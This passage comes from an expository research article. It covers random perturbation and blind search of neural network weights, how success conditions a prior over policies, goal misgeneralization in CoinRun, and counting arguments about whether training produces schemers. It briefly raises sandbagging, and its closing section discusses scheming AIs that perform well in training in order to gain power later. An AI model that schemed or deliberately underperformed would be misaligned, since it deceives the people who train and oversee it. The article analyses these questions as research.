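| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen 1.5B | 5.3 | −1.2 |

Some single perturbations thus brought real improvements, but all of these were smaller than the selection scores suggested. Results also vary between studies. For Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report a gain of only 0.3 points for the best single perturbation, even though they tried five times as many guesses.

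Cendra and colleagues mainly wanted to replace random guessing with Bayesian optimization, which uses all earlier scores to choose the next candidate. In one such run on GSM8K, test accuracy rose with the selection score until the selection score reached about 80%. The selection score then climbed to 88%, while test accuracy stayed near 68%. A better search can therefore just get better at finding candidates that score well on the selection questions by luck. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised accuracy on a small validation set by about 2.5 points for both the worst and the best runs.

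One of ten runs with Qwen 3B on Countdown found a single model that scored 34.5% on the test, compared with 15.5% for the base model. Further searches did not find that region of weight space again, even when they covered the same slice. Small improvements may be common around a pretrained model while large ones are rare.

### Formatting and constant answers

A model's score can rise without better reasoning, because a strict checker can mark a correct solution wrong when the answer is in the wrong place. Gan and Isola examined this on GSM8K with Qwen 3B, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. RandOpt fixed only the formatting on 19.0% of all test questions and produced newly correct solutions on 12.3%. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the answers newly marked correct.

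This share may not apply to the main comparison. The percentages imply that the base model scored about 56% under the strict checker, but it scored 79.8% in the main comparison. If that comparison used a more lenient checker, there were fewer formatting errors to repair.

In the chemistry task, the model must assign a reaction to one of ten classes. The shortcut here is simpler, since always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. In the rerun by Dufour and colleagues, full-weight noise and logit noise both reached exactly 31.9% on all three Qwen models. Qwen 1.5B rose from 6.3%, so a perturbation that gives the same answer to nearly every question would count as a chemistry expert. Near-constant policies may have helped random search on the Atari game Skiing in the same way.

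Noise might also undo sandbagging, in which a model has learned to perform below its ability. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely to explain their results, because RandOpt also improved the OLMo 7B base model, whose training data and methods are public. The model's score on Countdown rose from 9.8% to 30.2%.

### One model instead of fifty

If the gains came only from voting, they should disappear when the 50 models are merged into one. Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of the selected models and found little improvement. The merged model scored 68.4% on Countdown, compared with 66.6% for the base model, and did slightly worse than the base model on MATH-500. But this test is weak, because averaging 50 unrelated noise vectors shrinks the noise to about a seventh of its original length, which puts the merged model very close to the base model.

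The method of Zhang and colleagues, called CoRP, avoids this shrinkage:

1. Score 500 perturbations and average the best ones, giving more weight to higher scores.
2. Recompute the average with more weight on perturbations that point in a similar direction to the first average.
3. Stretch the result to a chosen length and add it to the base weights.
4. Test the new model on held-out questions, and keep the base model if the gain is not reliable.

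If the new model passes, the search can continue from there. CoRP raised the average score over 25 combinations of model and task from 41.9 to 50.0, using about 15% of RandOpt's training compute. It gives one answer per question instead of taking a vote, so voting cannot explain the gain, and random perturbations evidently carry information about which way to move the weights.

Zhang and colleagues also split the top-scoring perturbations into random halves and compared the directions in which each half varied most. These directions overlapped more than expected by chance in all 25 cases, but the average direction was reproducible in only ten. All the perturbations in a case were scored on the same questions, so some of the overlap could be specific to those questions.

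CoRP is an adaptive search, much like the evolution strategies that trained simulated robots. Qiu, Gan and colleagues had already used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025). They describe this as the first success at that scale without reducing the number of dimensions.

In Gan and Isola's comparison, evolution strategies tested 30 perturbations per step for 167 steps, about 5,000 in all, with each step building on the last. This raised a single Qwen 3B model from 10.0% to 55.6% on Countdown, while the best of 5,000 random perturbations of the pretrained weights reached 10.4%. A good single model was therefore reachable from the pretrained weights but rare among random perturbations of them.

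The number of steps also suggests that most directions have little effect on the score, although the search may instead have had only a short way to go. On the smooth slope used earlier to model adaptive search, 5,000 evaluations are enough for about 540 weights, while Qwen 3B has about 3 billion.

Gan and Isola used ordinary gradient training to compress the 50 voters into one model. They trained the base model on the voters' answers to hard questions. This raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the full vote's 76.4%.

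### Weights that already hold the skill

All of these results depend on pretraining. When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on Countdown from untrained weights, scores stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights, and gave only small gains at 0.5 billion. The gains grew rapidly from about 1.5 billion weights and shrank again once the base models already performed well.

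The density of good solutions around pretrained weights therefore doesn't measure how likely random initialization is to find one of them, because a random draw would first have to land near those weights. For the small language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the rarity of landing in one such neighbourhood at about 1.2 billion bits. If 60% of the neighbourhood consisted of good solutions, the further requirement of landing on a good one would add only 0.7 bits. Nearly all of the search for the solutions that RandOpt finds therefore happened during pretraining, though good solutions may also exist elsewhere.

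Experiments with other kinds of fine-tuning also suggest that the base model already has the skills. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, froze 18 language models and trained only one vector per layer, which they added unchanged to the network's internal activity for every input. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method which trains at least about a hundred times as many parameters, reached 74.5%. Vectors that are the same for every input cannot by themselves compute a different answer for each question, so the frozen model must have computed the answers.

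Random perturbations can bring out abilities that pretraining has made likely, but they contain no information about an arbitrary rule the model hasn't learned. Gröger and colleagues included tasks with such rules, such as a letter cipher, which a model can learn only from the fine-tuning data. Even if every perturbed copy of a model applied some substitution of the 26 letters, with all substitutions equally likely, a particular one would have a rarity of about 88 bits, and 5,000 guesses would almost certainly miss it.

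### Policies that act in the world

Each task in these studies requires a single answer. None of the studies tested RandOpt on a policy that acts over many steps, such as a software agent or a robot controller.

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) includes a small test of random changes to the weights of a pretrained robot policy. The policy, told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, often dropped the cube too early. Abbas and Seraj calculated a weight change that copied the effect of a clearer instruction, and this raised successes from 27 to 106 out of 128 episodes. Changes of the same size in random directions left the success rate the same.

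This suggests that a typical random change to the robot's weights is not enough to fix this error, even though the policy could perform the task when given clearer wording. It does not rule out a thicket around those weights, because Abbas and Seraj did not search thousands of perturbations for the best one.

Luck would be a bigger problem in a search of this kind. About a third of the outcomes changed when Abbas and Seraj reran episodes with the same weights. At that rate, chance alone gives the success rate over 128 episodes a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. The best of 5,000 equally good policies would then appear about 13 points better than it was.

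## What the hit rates imply about a prior over policies

A blind search can produce more than a hit rate. If it keeps every draw whose return reaches the threshold s, the kept networks are a random sample of the policies that succeed. Write P(π) for the prior probability of a policy π. Among the kept draws, its probability is

P(π | success) = P(π) / p(s) if π reaches s, and 0 if it does not.

This is Bayes' rule with success as the evidence. Discarding the failures leaves the proportions among the successful policies unchanged.

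Changing the threshold for success can change what a typical success looks like. The two-weight pole controller described earlier pushes towards the lean in a quarter of draws, away from it in a quarter, and always left in half. If the threshold is high enough that only pushing towards the lean passes, every kept draw does that. If a lower threshold also allows always pushing left, two-thirds of the kept draws do that, even though it is the worse of the two policies.

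Real searches depart from the formula. They measure returns with noise, so the formula must multiply P(π) by the chance that π's measured score passes. A search that keeps only the best of N draws yields one policy from roughly the top 1/N. Adaptive searches do not sample from this distribution, because their later candidates depend on earlier scores.

Gradient training also starts from a draw from μ, but it then changes the weights. The probability that it ends at π is the share of starting points that lead there, which may differ from the share of weights that compute π. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) give a heuristic reason to expect the two shares to match roughly. If one function has 10²⁰ times the volume of another, training could be biased a thousandfold towards the second and still nearly always reach the first. But if the volumes differ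 only tenfold, the same bias makes the second more likely.

Mingard and colleagues point to a similar pattern in evolution. Each folded shape is roughly as common among natural RNA molecules as among RNA molecules with random sequences.

### Tests on image classifiers

Classifiers are convenient for testing this because success is easy to define: the network labels every training image correctly. Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell odd from even handwritten digits, stopping as soon as a network made no errors on the 10,000 training images. They counted two networks as the same function if their answers agreed on all 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

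They repeated the training a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Guessing weights until 10,000 images fit would have taken far too long, so for comparison they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each method's results. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws, and the two methods usually gave a function probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

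The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian-process draws and 13.4% for the training runs. Training settings also affected the error. With Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the number of images per step from 32 to 512 increased it from 1.13% to 2.67%, although μ was the same. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as secondary to the prior.

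Their main comparison also conditions on fitting numerical targets rather than directly on success. They convert the Gaussian process's outputs into labels afterwards, so its draws only approximate random networks that classify the training images correctly.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew each of a network's weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the network if it classified all the training images correctly, a procedure they call Guess & Check. The network had over 10,000 weights, and the training sets contained only 2 to 32 images from two classes. The guessed networks generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD, even though some weights fit the training images and get 10,000 test images wrong.

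Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up more volume than bad ones, which they call the volume hypothesis. But they compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. In their slides, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced much of the agreement between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, but guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network leaves its classifications unchanged.

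Large starting weights hampered SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is so low that the gradients almost vanish and learning stops. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from weights that guessing had found, and it improved nearly all of them. The networks that generalize best must therefore be a small share of those that fit the data, at least with so few images.

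### More data, smaller gap

Guessing becomes impractical with larger training sets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. Volume is then a count of weight settings, which they estimated with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and penalizes combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. It adjusts the penalties until it visits all combinations about equally often. The final penalties give the relative number of weight settings for each combination.

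The table gives test accuracies in percent for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights and sorts images into ten classes. The "random" column gives the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images. Full gradient descent uses every training image at each step, while SGD uses a small batch.

| Images of | Training images | Random | SGD | Full gradient descent |
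|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 58.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

The advantage of training mostly shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein with those of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues used much more data and often found that typical networks that fit the data did as well as or better than networks trained with SGD. Mingard and colleagues also found a closer match between training and sampling as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

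How much the advantage shrinks depends on the measure. On digits, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

These tests suggest that the prior conditioned on success is a fair first guess at what training finds when few functions fit the data, but a poor one when many do.

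### Policies trained by reward

No comparable test on reinforcement-learning policies seems to exist. The closest is the gridworld experiment by Elliott and colleagues. Their idealized learner uses a soft version of conditioning on success, which lowers a policy's probability gradually as its regret grows instead of setting it to zero past a threshold. Real training went through phases in the order they had predicted, but this result does not measure how often training reaches each successful policy.

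Several features of reinforcement learning could break the match. The first is exploration, since an agent learns only from what it has tried. Elliott and colleagues let their learner judge a candidate policy from episodes that earlier policies played. It multiplies the regret of each episode by

(probability of the episode's actions under the candidate) / (their probability under the earlier policy).

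This estimate is correct on average if the earlier policy sometimes does everything that the candidate would do. But if the earlier policy tosses a coin between two actions, and the candidate picks the same action 20 times in a row, only about one episode in a million matches the candidate, and the rest get a weight of zero. After 1,000 episodes, the learner would almost certainly have no matching episode, and would estimate the candidate's regret as zero however badly it performs.

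Blind search avoids this problem because each sampled policy is run on its own episodes. Most of the trained set-ups on MountainCarContinuous scored no better than standing still. Conditioning the prior on a return of 90 rules out standing still, so it would have mispredicted those results.

Another difficulty is that a policy's training data change as it learns, whereas a classifier sees the same images throughout training. An agent that finds a reward on the left may stop visiting the right, and so never get the data that could correct the habit. Such accidents may affect which successful policy it learns more than each policy's volume in parameter space does.

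Some methods also use bootstrapping, which means they train their predictions of future reward partly on their own predictions for later states. DQN computes these targets with an older copy of the network, which it periodically replaces with the current one. The targets therefore change during training, so there is no fixed training set for a random draw to fit.

Evolution strategies would be a good place to start testing because they avoid bootstrapping and score each candidate on its own episodes. The eight-weight CartPole network would suit this because 10,000 draws give more than 300 successes. An experimenter could show the successful networks and several hundred trained ones the same observations, then compare how often each pattern of actions occurs in the two groups.

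### Simple functions and simple policies

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that randomly drawn weights are more likely to produce simple functions, meaning those with a short description, and that the probabilities of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude. In the digits experiment, the Gaussian-process draws averaged fewer than two errors on 100 test images. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label those images, more than half make between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer.

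Teney and colleagues used this preference to reinterpret Guess & Check. They reproduced its success with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they call an "unbiased learner". They therefore attribute the success to how the network's weights determine its function, and consider "loss landscapes" a slightly misleading name for the cause.

A preference for simple functions also helps explain why a guess that passes a test may keep working afterwards. Pakman and colleagues summarize an argument for this from two earlier papers on guessing. If the target function has prior probability p, the search tries about 1/p functions before finding it, as if choosing from a list of that length. The number of examples needed to rule out bad candidates therefore grows with log(1/p), regardless of how many weights the network has.

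The same reasoning applies to policies. Suppose that one random draw in 2¹⁷ is a good policy (a rarity of 17 bits), and that a search accepts any draw that succeeds from all m independent starting positions. A flawed policy that fails from one start in ten passes with probability 0.9^m. In the worst case, where every other draw is flawed this way, about 2¹⁷ · 0.9^m flawed policies pass before the first good one. Random idle steps allow at most 31 starts in a deterministic Atari game, and with 31 starts about 5,000 flawed policies pass. Reducing that number to 0.05 takes about 140 starts.

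Simplicity is less clearly an advantage in a policy than in a classifier. A constant classifier cannot fit a training set with two classes, and Peleg and Hein note that random networks can be worse than coin-tossing at fitting a few images because they tend to give constant answers. But the simplest policy, which always takes the same action, may score well in a game such as Skiing. The simplicity of random networks therefore raises the hit rate on tasks that reward crude or persistent behaviour, and probably lowers it on tasks that need varied responses. The Frostbite policy that Such and colleagues report jumps up and down many times, which suggests that not all successful policies are constant.

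Architecture can shift the preference, as the weight-agnostic networks demonstrated in an extreme form.

### The same return with different goals

Two policies can earn the same return in training and still pursue different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in the standard game it is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin scores the same as one that runs to the right end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, trained agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

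The score on such a test is only a rough guide to the agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent kept running after it missed a coin, so the paper suggests that it was merely better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

A hit rate for the standard game would add up both kinds of success. Suppose that coin-seekers have a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ and end-seekers 2⁻³⁰. The hit rate is the sum, or about one in 1,047,600, and the odds that a successful draw seeks the coin are

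2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻³⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

If the two probabilities were swapped, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 for the end-seekers but the hit rate would be the same, so even a perfect measurement of it could not distinguish the two cases. To distinguish them, a blind search would have to classify its successes. Finding one policy of the rarer class would take about a billion draws on average, thousands of times as many as the Atari searches made.

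A learner whose result depends on its path may more often find the class of policy that is rarer under the prior. Suppose that gradient training leads to a coin-seeker from one starting point in 1,000 and to an end-seeker from one in ten. Training then produces 100 end-seekers for every coin-seeker, although coin-seekers fill 1,024 times as much of the prior. This is plausible if returns rise steadily toward the rarer class and stay flat around the other, because adaptive search can follow a slope to an extremely small region.

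In the real CoinRun, moving right probably earns reward before the agent has learned to recognize coins, and learning more earns nothing extra on the standard levels. The prior may also favour running right, because it is a simple behaviour. Nobody has measured that prior, so we cannot tell from the trained agents whether they run right because such policies occupy more of parameter space or because of the path training took.

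The classifier tests suggest caution here, because training and sampling differed most when few examples constrained the function. The standard CoinRun levels don't constrain whether an agent learns to seek the coin or the end of the level, but more varied levels do. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

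None of the random-search studies measured how their successes divided between goals. CartPole would allow a limited version of this test, because some networks that score 200 may hold the cart steady while others let it drift slowly. Longer episodes would separate the two kinds. If 300 successes all behaved the same way, the rule of three would put the other kind at less than about 1% of successes.

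### Counting arguments

Which of the successful policies training selects also matters in a dispute about advanced AI. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training might produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a counting argument. In this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific kind of goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any ambitious long-term goal, because earning reward now would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later, so there are many more ways to be a schemer.

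Carlsmith also considers an argument that schemers might have simpler goals. He finds it less persuasive because the gain in simplicity seems small to him.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect Ys, an X is the more likely result. The disagreement is largely about whether such a count helps predict the result when selection is not uniform.

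Belrose and Pope reject the argument in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They compare it to a counting argument that would predict overfitting, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit and generalize. Yet trained networks usually generalize. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, a uniform choice among the functions that fit would get about half of the test images wrong, but trained networks got fewer than 2% wrong.

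Defenders of counting arguments reply that this comparison benefits from hindsight, because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting and nobody has comparable methods against scheming. The Guess & Check results partly answer this. Without any training method, random weights that fit 16 training images averaged 82.8% accuracy on new digits, where chance would give 50%. But people also designed the architecture, and they had already kept the designs that worked.

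Another reply replaces the uniform count with a looser claim. If there are many ways to become a schemer and we know little about how training selects among them, then scheming deserves real weight as a possibility. Some critics find this version stronger but still weak, because equally loose reasoning would have predicted overfitting.

The disagreement is more precise when stated in prior probabilities instead of counts. Suppose there is one suitable non-scheming policy, with a prior probability of 2⁻³⁰, and 2²⁰ schemers, about a million. If each schemer has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, their total is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the non-schemer is favoured by 1,024 to 1. If each has 2⁻⁴⁵, the same number of schemers totals 2⁻²⁵ and they are favoured by 32 to 1.

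Random-search results are mainly evidence against the version of the counting argument that treats all policies as equally likely. Random weights produce some policies far more often than this would predict. In the ten-cell corridor, only one of the 1,024 possible policies succeeds, but half of all random weight draws produce it. This supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions or goals as if each were equally likely.

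This support is weak for claims about scheming. The networks in the random-search studies balance poles and play simple games, and nothing suggests that any of them could plan around its own training. A non-uniform prior could favour schemers just as well as non-schemers. In principle, researchers could compare the two by estimating the local volume around a trained network of each kind, but the estimates would miss every other region where networks have the same goal, and training might not find policies in proportion to their volume.
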